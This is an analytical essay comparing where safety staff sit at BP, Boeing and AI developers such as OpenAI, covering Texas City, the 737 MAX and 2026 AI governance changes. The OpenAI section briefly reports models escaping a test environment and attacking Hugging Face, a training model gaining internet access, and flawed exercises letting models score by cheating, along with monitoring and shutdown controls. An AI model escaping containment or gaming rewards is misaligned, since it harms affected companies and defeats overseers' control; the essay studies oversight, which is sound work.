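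Hopkins thinks BP's structure produced its culture. *Organising for Safety*, Process Safety Training's summary of his book, describes his view that decentralized companies let profit and production take precedence over safety. He therefore doubts that campaigns to change workers' attitudes achieve much. In Safety Solutions he called for a chief risk officer who reports to the chief executive and has the power to set and impose a company's way of working.

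His argument for a separate reporting line is strongest when a site manager has a financial reason to reject a specialist's advice. The combined annual reports did not alert Browne to the rise in leaks at Texas City, but a separate reporting line might have.

The objection to a powerful central safety function, as to airline safety offices, is that it weakens line managers' responsibility for their own operations. After Texas City, BP insisted that line managers must remain accountable for safety. Baker and colleagues also wanted line managers to be more accountable, and recommended better coordinated support for them. They found that head office had overloaded refinery staff with well-meant initiatives and may have made process safety worse.

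Adding central bodies can also make it less clear who is responsible. In 2006 Mogford was responsible for putting BP's process safety standards into practice, while the head of its technology function was responsible for writing them. Mogford told the panel that his function's relationship with a new safety group in the refining business was only "about 80 percent figured out".

The objection is a weaker defense of BP's arrangement before 2005. Line managers already had full responsibility for process safety, but their contracts rewarded them for other things. They could have kept that responsibility even if a specialist had the power to delay a dangerous restart. BP's experience supports Hopkins's view that a separate reporting line is needed, but Amoco's central group left the old stack in place, which suggests that such a line also needs money and authority.

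### The deaths at Toledo

On September 20, 2022, a fire killed two brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey, at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, that BP operated and partly owned. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2024) found that liquid naphtha, a flammable petroleum product, had escaped from a pressurized vessel during an emergency and formed a vapor cloud, which caught fire. Insurance Journal (2024) put the release at more than 23,000 pounds and the cost at about $597 million, including lost use of the refinery.

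Problems had been building for a day before the fire. More than 3,700 alarms sounded in the final 12 hours, distracting operators and delaying their response to the critical ones, Chemistry World reported. BP had investigated a related incident in the same part of the refinery in 2019 but had not added safeguards. The company had made a similar mistake at Texas City, where it failed to investigate most of the earlier releases from the same stack.

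A central safety function should be good at following up an incident like the one in 2019, because its staff can press a refinery for a permanent fix and warn other sites. The lack of new safeguards counts against BP's system as a whole, but it doesn't show whether the central specialists missed the problem, raised it without success or never heard about it.

A specialist's access to the chief executive would have helped little during the emergency. In *CSB releases final report on fatal bp-Husky Toledo refinery explosion*, Majid reports that Steve Owens, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, said the fire showed the importance of giving employees tools such as the authority to stop work. Operators facing thousands of alarms need to be able to shut a unit down themselves and to know in advance which conditions require it.

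## Boeing: reporting lines and delegated certification before and after the 737 MAX crashes

Unlike BP's safety specialists, who worked only for BP, about 1,500 Boeing employees also approved parts of the company's designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing paid and managed them and, from 2009, also chose them. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of Boeing's new 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. Investigators asked why these employees had not alerted the FAA to the danger.

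### How the FAA certifies an airplane

The FAA approves an airliner's design with a type certificate, the manufacturer's production system with a production certificate, and each finished airplane with an airworthiness certificate. The manufacturer must show that it complies with the rules, and the FAA must find that it does.

A manufacturer with a new design first applies to the FAA and settles which rules the design must meet. It then writes certification plans, which set out the tests and analyses that will show compliance. The FAA decides which plans and findings its own engineers will review and which it will delegate. Boeing applied in 2012 to certify the MAX as a change to the original 737, which dated from 1967, so the FAA could concentrate on the parts Boeing had changed and the areas those changes affected. The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017.

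Delegated authority lets a company's employees grant approvals on a regulator's behalf. If Boeing designs a new pump, for example, one of its engineers might run the tests and another, acting for the FAA, might decide whether the results meet its rules. The second engineer knows the pump well but also works for Boeing.

### From the regulator's designees to the company's

The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years. It used to appoint individual engineers, many of them employed by manufacturers, and assign each a contact at the agency who supervised the work. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) quoted a former Boeing engineer as saying of the old system that "we knew we'd lose our livelihood if we didn't maintain the integrity" of decisions made for the FAA. The threat of removal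 may have been weaker than this suggests, because the FAA rarely removed anyone, and one removal took more than three years.

In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) program. Under an ODA, the FAA authorizes a company to select and manage the employees who act for the regulator. Boeing received its authorization in 2009, according to Aviation News Online's *FAA panel condemns Boeing safety culture*. During the MAX program these employees were called authorized representatives.

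Boeing's managers and advisers now stood between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of questions the specialists received. Representatives had to try to settle concerns inside Boeing first. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that they could contact the FAA directly only to understand a documented way of complying with a rule, and that they then had to give Boeing's ODA a summary of the conversation. The review team, which included staff from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, thought these procedures could stop concerns from reaching the FAA.

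### Why the FAA delegates

The FAA lacks the staff to do the certification work alone. In 2019 its office for overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. The office had to review the work the FAA had kept for itself and supervise Boeing's 1,500 representatives. It assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's airliner programs.

The FAA would also find it hard to match Boeing's knowledge. An engineer who has spent ten years on a flight control system understands it better than a newly hired inspector, and the FAA would probably have to recruit many of its experts from the manufacturers. Most aviation regulators delegate for this reason. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays sufficiently involved. The American safety record before the crashes partly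 supports this. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when manufacturers were approving most of their own work.

But a regulator without enough staff to certify an airplane may also lack the staff to supervise the people who certify it on the regulator's behalf. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, unions representing its engineers and inspectors warned that the office responsible for Boeing was devoting few resources to oversight. They also doubted that later audits would find unsafe features that company employees had already approved.

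Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA was supposed to focus on new or safety-critical designs and delegate familiar, low-risk ones to the manufacturer. The FAA can tell these apart only if the manufacturer explains what is new, and Boeing did not do so for the MAX's flight control software.

### MCAS

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could push the airplane's nose down without the pilots' command. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines and their position on the wing made the airplane less stable in some conditions. The software relied on only one of the airplane's two sensors that measured its angle to the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could activate repeatedly, as it did more than 20 times before the first crash.

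In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four authorized representatives knew about the test. No rule required them to tell the FAA, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them did.

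In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system. According to their minutes, presenting it as a new function could have "a greater certification and training impact", and an authorized representative agreed with the plan. Boeing's lawyer later told the House Committee that the employees had decided to keep using the name MCAS, but according to the same minutes they would use that name only internally.

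Boeing had a financial reason to avoid a simulator training requirement. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required pilots who already flew the previous 737 to train in a simulator. Across Southwest's orders and options, the discount could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House Committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

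By then the FAA had delegated the certification of MCAS, including safety documents it had planned to review itself. Across the MAX program, Boeing's share of certification tasks rose from 28 of 87 in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016. Boeing did not update its certification plans for MCAS or tell the FAA's oversight office about the redesign. Some people at the FAA knew, because its test pilots had taken part in flight tests that the redesign affected, but they did not tell the other offices.

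### Where the objections stopped

In December 2015, an authorized representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, MCAS worked against a test pilot who was trying to adjust the airplane, and a representative raised concerns about repeated activation and false sensor readings. Colleagues, particularly Boeing's test pilots, discounted the concerns. Boeing concluded that there was "No real requirement violation" and made only minor adjustments, and nobody passed the concerns to the FAA.

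More than two years before the first crash, the representatives were close enough to the work to notice the problems that later contributed to both crashes, so better access to information would have added little. They needed a way to get a second opinion from someone outside the program, and a reason to ask for one even when the design met the rules.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought greater FAA involvement would likely have led to a safer MCAS. That is plausible, because an engineer new to the system might well have asked why it depended on one sensor. But the FAA's own guidance encouraged the mistaken assumption about how quickly pilots would react, so FAA engineers could have missed that part of the danger too.

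Boeing's reporting lines also left it unclear who was responsible for the design. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, was one of the two managers who approved the redesign. He told the House Committee that he had not known MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond. Teal relied on engineers who did not formally report to him, although he said that in another sense they all did. Boeing had given him restricted stock options after the MAX's first flight to thank him for keeping to schedule.

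### The 2016 survey on undue pressure

Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives in 2016, while they were working on the MAX. Of those who responded, 39 percent perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29 percent were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. These figures may not describe all the representatives, because people who felt pressured may have been more likely to respond, or too worried to respond. Still, since some representatives were concerned about reporting pressure, a low number of complaints would have been poor evidence that there was little of it.

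The FAA already had reason for concern. Its settlement with Boeing, which took effect in January 2016, barred the two most senior people in Boeing's ODA from advocating for the company. Teal and the MAX program's general manager knew about the survey, but both dismissed the idea that undue pressure was a significant issue.

Pressure also affected the regulator. In a survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff in 2019 and 2020, 49 percent of respondents believed that the agency would not address safety concerns. In the branch that certifies aircraft, 56 percent thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff responded, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure had independently found cases where FAA managers overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favor, including one about lightning protection on the 787. Returning every decision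 to the FAA would therefore have removed Boeing's control over the pay and promotion of the people making those decisions, but not its influence on the agency. The Committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report, though its account of MCAS largely agrees with the international review's.

### Changes after the crashes

Boeing's board created a permanent aerospace safety committee in August 2019. The next month, the company announced that its engineers would report to its chief engineer instead of mainly to the managers of airplane programs. An engineer on the MAX would now have a boss whose main job was engineering rather than delivering that airplane on time. Hopkins had recommended a similar arrangement for process safety.

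Boeing also created a product safety office, which took over management of the ODA and investigated complaints of undue pressure. Its head, Beth Pasztor, reported to both the chief engineer and the board's committee. She had been the lead administrator of Boeing's ODA, so she knew its problems well but was partly responsible for them.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, made it unlawful for a company's supervisors to interfere with the work of employees who act for the FAA, now called unit members. It also required manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that, like MCAS, operate critical flight controls without a command from the crew.

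| | Individual designees before ODA | Boeing's representatives during the MAX program | Unit members since the 2020 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose them | The FAA | Boeing | Boeing, but the FAA must approve new members |
| Who paid and promoted them | Their employer, if they were not independent consultants | Boeing | Boeing |
| Contact with the FAA | A regular contact who supervised their work | Mostly through Boeing's managers and advisers | Boeing may not forbid direct contact |

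The law gave the FAA a say in appointments and made it easier for unit members to speak to the agency, but Boeing still decided their pay and promotion. A manager who breaks the law by shouting at a unit member is much easier to catch than one who retaliates with a slightly smaller raise the next year.

### The expert panel's report

The law also required an outside panel to review how manufacturers used their delegated powers, as Forecast International's *ODA Review Panel Issues Report on Boeing’s Safety Culture* (2024) explains. The panel's report, which the FAA published in February 2024, drew on more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews. It contained 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

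The panel found that Boeing's reorganization of the ODA had made unit members more independent by reducing managers' opportunities to interfere with them or retaliate against them. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings used to decide whom to furlough, according to the summary in Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024). The panel thought the remaining potential for retaliation affected how well unit members could do their delegated work.

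Koenig (2024) reported that employees responsible for checking airplanes also questioned whether Boeing's reporting systems would let them raise problems without fear of retaliation. An inspector who expects retaliation may keep quiet even if none would follow, though these doubts do not prove that Boeing was punishing people.

The panel described a "disconnect" between senior managers and the rest of the company over safety culture. It also found, according to a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee, that people across Boeing did not thoroughly understand the company's safety management procedures. Boeing's new committee and safety office may have improved the information reaching the board but made little difference to a mechanic deciding whether to report a mistake.

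Boeing replied in its *2024 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2024) that it was improving its safety management system and encouraging employees to speak up. The FAA accepted all 53 of the review panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to the agency's page on the *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that an employee had pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had decided that the airplane did not meet the standards. The new law had not ended this kind of pressure, but the FAA learned about it this time, whereas it had not learned about the objections to MCAS.

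### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, as the panel was finishing its report, a door plug, which covers an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug in September 2023 so that others could repair nearby rivets. Nobody recorded the opening as required, so no inspector knew to check the bolts after workers closed the plug.

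In 2025 the NTSB concluded that Boeing had failed to give its factory workers enough training, guidance and oversight to follow the process for removing parts. It also found that the FAA had not made Boeing fix repeated problems with that process. Boeing's 2019 changes had dealt mainly with engineers and senior safety managers, so they offered little protection against a missing record on the factory floor.

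Earlier, in June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the same Renton factory, warned the head of the 737 program that pressure to meet the schedule was affecting quality and safety. Pierson testified that when he said the military would stop production in such conditions, the program head replied that the military was "not a profit-making organization". Pierson could reach a senior manager, but that manager was also responsible for output, and Boeing continued to increase production.

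The accident also shows that a regulator can take powers back from a company and still miss a defect. The FAA had issued the airworthiness certificates for all new MAX airplanes since 2019, including the one that lost its door plug. By the time its inspectors saw that airplane, interior panels hid the place where the bolts should have been. Skift's *Boeing's Safety Culture Falls Short, FAA Expert Panel Says* reports that the expert panel did not investigate the accident but said such quality problems "amplified" its concerns.

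### Boeing's delegated powers in 2026

Boeing kept its ODA throughout, and the FAA renewed it for three years from June 2025. But the company lost the power to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. The FAA began to restore that power in September 2025, with Boeing and the agency issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

In July 2026 the FAA let Boeing resume certifying all new MAX and 787 airplanes as airworthy. Walsh (2026) reported in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* that the decision followed an eight-month safety review. Funk (2026) reported in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that Boeing and the FAA had been reaching similar findings as they alternated weeks certifying airplanes. The FAA had also raised its limit on MAX production, imposed after the door plug accident, from 38 airplanes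 a month to 47.

The alternating weeks allowed an unusually direct comparison between a company's inspectors and a regulator's. The two groups' similar findings suggest that Boeing's staff were not much more lenient, at least while they knew the FAA was comparing the results. But both groups inspected nearly finished airplanes, so both could have missed a fault hidden behind an interior panel. The comparison also provides little evidence about whether unit members would now object to a dangerous design, because an airworthiness certificate confirms that a particular airplane matches a design the FAA has already approved.

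The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said that government inspectors could now look for defects earlier in production. This is a good argument for delegation, since an inspector who watches workers close a door plug can see whether they have put the bolts back. But the argument holds only if the FAA uses the time saved by delegating to put inspectors on the factory floor.

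## OpenAI and other AI developers: where safety staff sit

The members of Boeing's unit are company employees, but a regulator can still refuse to certify an airplane. US law does not require a regulator to approve a new AI model before it is released, so the developer's executives and board decide whether it is safe enough to release. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has moved its safety staff several times since 2023, and by July 2026 most of them worked under the same executive as its researchers.

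### Separate teams from 2023

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Later that year it added a Preparedness team to assess catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, dates the team's founding rules to December 2023. The rules also created a Safety Advisory Group. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the Preparedness team would test the limits of the most capable models and write up the results.

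OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and Leike complained that safety had lost out to new products. OpenAI moved the remaining members into other research groups. It also closed two smaller teams, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment in February 2026.

The closures probably reduced oversight at OpenAI less than the list suggests. Superalignment did research and had no say over releases, so closing it removed protected staff and computing power but did not remove a check on releases. Preparedness was closer to an oversight body, because other people used its reports to decide whether a model was safe to release.

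### The July 2026 merger

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in July 2026 that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. Stan's summary of Wired's reporting, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026), noted that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research leader.

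The news came out days after OpenAI began responding to a serious security incident in which models it was testing escaped a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The timing alone doesn't show that the two events are connected.

OpenAI's reasons for putting safety inside model development are clearest in the training guidelines it published that September. Much of the work they describe has to happen before or during training. For example, staff review the training data and repair flawed exercises that would let a model score well by cheating. A specialist who first sees the model just before launch can measure the resulting bad behavior but may have no quick way to remove it. OpenAI also wants research leaders to be accountable for safety so that their teams give it priority, which is the usual argument for making line managers responsible for their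 risks.

That is a good argument for embedding safety staff in training teams, but a weaker one for having their most senior manager also run research. BP's specialists after 2010 worked inside the operating businesses but reported to the chief executive through a separate function, so a company can embed safety staff without putting their most senior manager in charge of delivery. Glaese's position is more like that of the Nimrod team leader or the director of Naval Reactors, who were each responsible for both delivery and safety. The arrangement worked much better at Naval Reactors, which had strong checks on the director.

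### The August dispute over Preparedness

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and moved responsibility for subjects such as biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that no single team now had the whole picture. Constantin added that nobody appeared to have lost a job and that the company described the change as streamlining ahead of a public share sale.

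An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin's publication, The Next Web, that "we have not disbanded the Preparedness team". The company's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom the spokesperson called the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

Both versions have a separate leader for each risk, so the disagreement is mostly about whether these people still form a team. This matters because some dangers cross subjects. A model that is good at both hacking and improving AI systems might worry someone who reads both sets of results more than it worries either specialist. OpenAI has kept this part of the old team's job if Jain or someone on her staff compares the results, but it may have lost it if each leader reports separately on one subject, regardless of what the team is called.

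Under either account, if the July arrangement still holds, the risk leaders report to Jain, who reports to Glaese. OpenAI's reply therefore answers the charge that it abolished the work, but not the concern that the work now depends on research management.

### Who decides on a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides responsibility for a model's safeguards among three bodies. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends which safeguards the model needs. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee, a board committee, oversees these decisions.

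The framework also sets thresholds for how dangerous a model's abilities are. At the "High" threshold, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before it releases the model. At "Critical", it also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance document in May to explain how it meets new laws, and confirmed there that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

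The advisory group has less power than its place in the process suggests. Like an airline's safety manager, it advises people who also want the launch to go ahead, and some of its own members may want that too. Only the board committee is clearly outside research management. It is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Sam Altman, the chief executive, joined the committee when the board formed it in 2024 but left within months.

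In the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman, Kolter testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had asked on many other occasions for information or more data before its final review. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit business, called this limited evidence that the nonprofit was trying to do its job. It also noted that the committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release.

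The committee's two formal requests are more than many safety bodies have made. NASA's head of safety never tried to ground the shuttle over foam before Columbia was lost. But the testimony comes from the committee's own chair, and the number is hard to judge without knowing how many releases the committee reviewed and what it found in those two. The committee also depends on employees to report problems. If a risk leader's doubts become milder as they pass up through Jain, Glaese and the leadership, the committee may approve a model it would otherwise have delayed.

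### The training guidelines

The July incident happened during testing, before anyone proposed releasing the main model involved, so a committee that reviews launches would have acted too late. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

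*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news account by 卜, describes the steps in OpenAI's training safety guidelines. Suppose a team wants to train a model on several weeks of programming tasks. It first writes a case explaining how the training avoids teaching bad behavior, how the computers contain the model, and how staff will monitor it. Someone else then writes a dissent report, which looks for flaws in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond to the report. The case and the dissent report go to senior leaders, each of whom can veto the run.

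The senior leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance appraisal takes this into account. The apparent effect of bonuses at Texas City is a reason to take appraisals seriously. But a leader whose appraisal depends on a safety case also has reason to want a persuasive one. Rewarding leaders for finding and fixing gaps would be safer than rewarding them for cases that reviewers pass without comment.

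| Person or body | Power under the guidelines | Independent of research management? |
|---|---|---|
| Head of research or a research vice president | Can veto the run | No |
| Chief scientist | Can veto the run | No, since this is a senior research post |
| Head of safety | Can veto the run | Not since the July merger, which put safety under Glaese |
| Author of the dissent report | Can criticize the case and get a response | Partly at best, depending on who appraises the author |
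| Safety and Security Committee | Can see the safety case | Yes |
| Auditors | Can get enough access to check the case | Yes if they come from outside, though OpenAI grants the access |

Everyone with a veto over training therefore works in research or reports to someone who runs research. The head of safety might have to use her veto against her own boss, who could be one of the other reviewers. Three vetoes still have some value because the reviewers may worry about different things. But they could all make the same mistake if they rely on the same test results or want the model finished by the same date.

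The committee is independent, but its best-documented power is over releases. For training, the guidelines give it only access to the safety case. NASA's safety office had a similar gap in its powers once Columbia was in orbit.

The dissent report could be the most useful step if its author knows the technology and has nothing to lose. 卜 does not make clear whether the author must come from a different team. Someone from the training team would know the work better but would be criticizing close colleagues, and an author from elsewhere in research might still hope to join that team later.

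If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run should pause automatically, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). This safeguard does not require anyone to confront a manager. However, someone still has to decide which alerts count as high priority, and staff could acknowledge an alert without dealing with it.

### Reviews before each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, extends review to the whole life of a model. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes three stages: research, use by OpenAI staff, and release to customers. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or delay the release.

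The review before internal use fills an important gap because a model that employees use for everyday work can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, so it could do serious damage without ever reaching a customer. The Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them. The word "may" allows the company to approve a model without involving the group, which is reasonable for minor updates but would be worrying for a new flagship model.

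The rules also let any employee propose that OpenAI publicly disclose an incident. If people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. An engineer can therefore raise an embarrassing failure without her manager's permission, but company leaders make the final decision on whether to disclose it.

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both the Hugging Face incident and early signs that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a model in training gained limited internet access. These pauses suggest that research managers will sometimes give up time for safety. But both followed an incident, so they don't show whether anyone would take the harder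 step of stopping a run because of a dissent report before anything has gone wrong.

In the September case, the monitoring system detected the behavior within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. It has since built a central control that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This removes the technical delay, but it won't help much if the person on duty is unsure whether she is allowed to give the order, or expects trouble for stopping an expensive run over a false alarm.

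### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned after three and a half years at OpenAI and explained why in The Atlantic on October 3. He had led transparency work on the safety team, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) adds that he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches.

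According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He blamed culture more than missing rules. OpenAI releases models, looks for problems, then improves its safeguards, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Robinson called this trial and error, which "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and warned that the failures were growing as models became more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wanted the kind of rigor found in nuclear plants.

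OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. The changes since July support that, but they also fit Robinson's description of safeguards that improve after each failure. A better defense of iterative deployment is Thezvi's 2023 argument that no team of testers, however skilled, can find everything the whole internet will find in a model after release. Some trial and error is therefore unavoidable, and it works well while the errors are small and reversible. Robinson's criticism is strongest for models that can do serious harm before anyone notices the error.

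He had an unusually good view of how the rules worked in practice, although someone who drafted the rules may also prefer to blame the culture. Other reporting is consistent with his account. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation carried by The Straits Times, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the July incident to warn that the company was not doing enough about security. The executives reportedly told them that the tests had to move ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. As at Texas City, the warning reached people with the power to act, so a separate reporting line would have helped only if it led to someone less concerned about the release date.

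### Three dismissals

Around the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A spokesperson said they had broken company policy on access to sensitive information and had mishandled it outside established procedures. The three disputed this in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another oversight body. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that they had followed the company's norms at the time, that policies for working with outside investigators were still changing, and that they had not leaked to the press. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email through access that the IT department had failed to remove, and had reported it within minutes.

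Outsiders can't settle who is right without the company's evidence, but the letter's argument about the effect on other staff doesn't depend on who is right. If staff don't know which conversations with outside experts could get them fired, they will probably have fewer of those conversations, including useful ones. OpenAI also lost Wang, who had helped lead the safety cases program, just as it was putting the training guidelines into practice. A company can enforce its confidentiality rules and still protect safety work, but it needs to make the rules clear beforehand.

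The three also urged OpenAI to keep Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four outside organizations that study or test AI models: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They work in a secure space at OpenAI and assess model alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

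These assessors resemble the Naval Reactors representatives at shipyards, except that OpenAI invited them and can decide not to continue the pilot. The protocols cover disputes, publication, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The last two are necessary because the field is small. Balesni, for instance, helped found Apollo Research before joining OpenAI.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

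Other developers also combine research leadership with safety decisions, but they differ in who must be told about a serious risk. Anthropic's counterpart to the Preparedness Framework is its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The 2025 version gave the main decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Before releasing a model that needed stronger safeguards, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) also lists escalation to both bodies in high-risk cases.

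The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and it can appoint a majority of the board. That makes it more independent than any internal safety team, but it is far from the daily work, and it is told of decisions, which is a weaker check than having to approve them. The Responsible Scaling Officer was closer to the work but much less independent of it. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, held the post in 2025.

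Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* required "appropriate corporate governance bodies" to review and approve the response plan when a model reached an alert threshold. The 2025 text gave three examples: the lab's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The power to approve plans made these bodies stronger than OpenAI's advisory group, which made recommendations. But Shane Legg, a co-founder and the lab's chief AGI scientist, led the first council, while the third belonged to the parent company and was presumably further from the lab's research managers. The wording "such as" and "and/or" let Google choose which of them reviewed a particular plan.

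xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, described a thinner structure in its 2025 risk management framework. It planned to name a "risk owner" for each major danger, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, who would be responsible for reducing it. A named owner is better than nobody, but airlines and the British armed forces also have a safety office or a regulator to check the owner's judgment. If an xAI risk owner also had to get the model out on time, naming that person would show whom to blame after an accident but would give nobody else the job of objecting before one.

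## What the cases share, where they differ, and what each arrangement costs

Each row of the table covers one group of safety staff in the period that best tested them. The BP row, for example, describes Texas City just before the explosion.

| Safety staff | Reporting line | Who paid them | What they could see | What they could stop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Reactors field representatives | The program's director | Naval Reactors | Work on site, on any shift | Any unsafe operation | No reactor accident, by the program's own account |
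| EDF's internal nuclear inspectors | A safety director outside station management | EDF | The plant, its logs and its meetings | Nothing directly; they advise and escalate | A level 2 event at Torness after EDF delayed known corrections |
| Airline safety offices | Often the accountable executive | The airline | Confidential reports and, at many airlines, flight data | Nothing directly; department heads accept the risks | No clear evidence either way |
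| NASA safety staff, 1986–2003 | The head of safety to the Administrator; most others to center directors | Largely the programs they checked | Mostly the programs' own analyses | A launch, but not decisions made in flight | Columbia lost, 7 dead |
| Nimrod team's safety staff, 2001–06 | A team leader who also ran the budget | The Ministry of Defence | The contractor's full reports | The team leader could reject the safety case | XV230 lost, 14 dead |
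| Military Aviation Authority, since 2010 | Outside the flying commands | The Ministry of Defence | A sample of the work, plus reports | Flying, at a unit or across a fleet | More error reports; fatal accidents continued |
| BP process safety engineers, Texas City, 2004–05 | Through the head of health, safety and environment to the site leader | BP | Many of the dangers, which they reported | Very little; they reviewed and advised | Explosion, 15 dead |
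| Boeing's authorized representatives, 737 MAX | Boeing managers | Boeing | The design, early and in detail | Approvals they gave for the FAA | Two crashes, 346 dead |
| OpenAI's safety staff, since July 2026 | An executive who also runs research | OpenAI | Models during training | The head of safety can veto a training run | Too early to judge |

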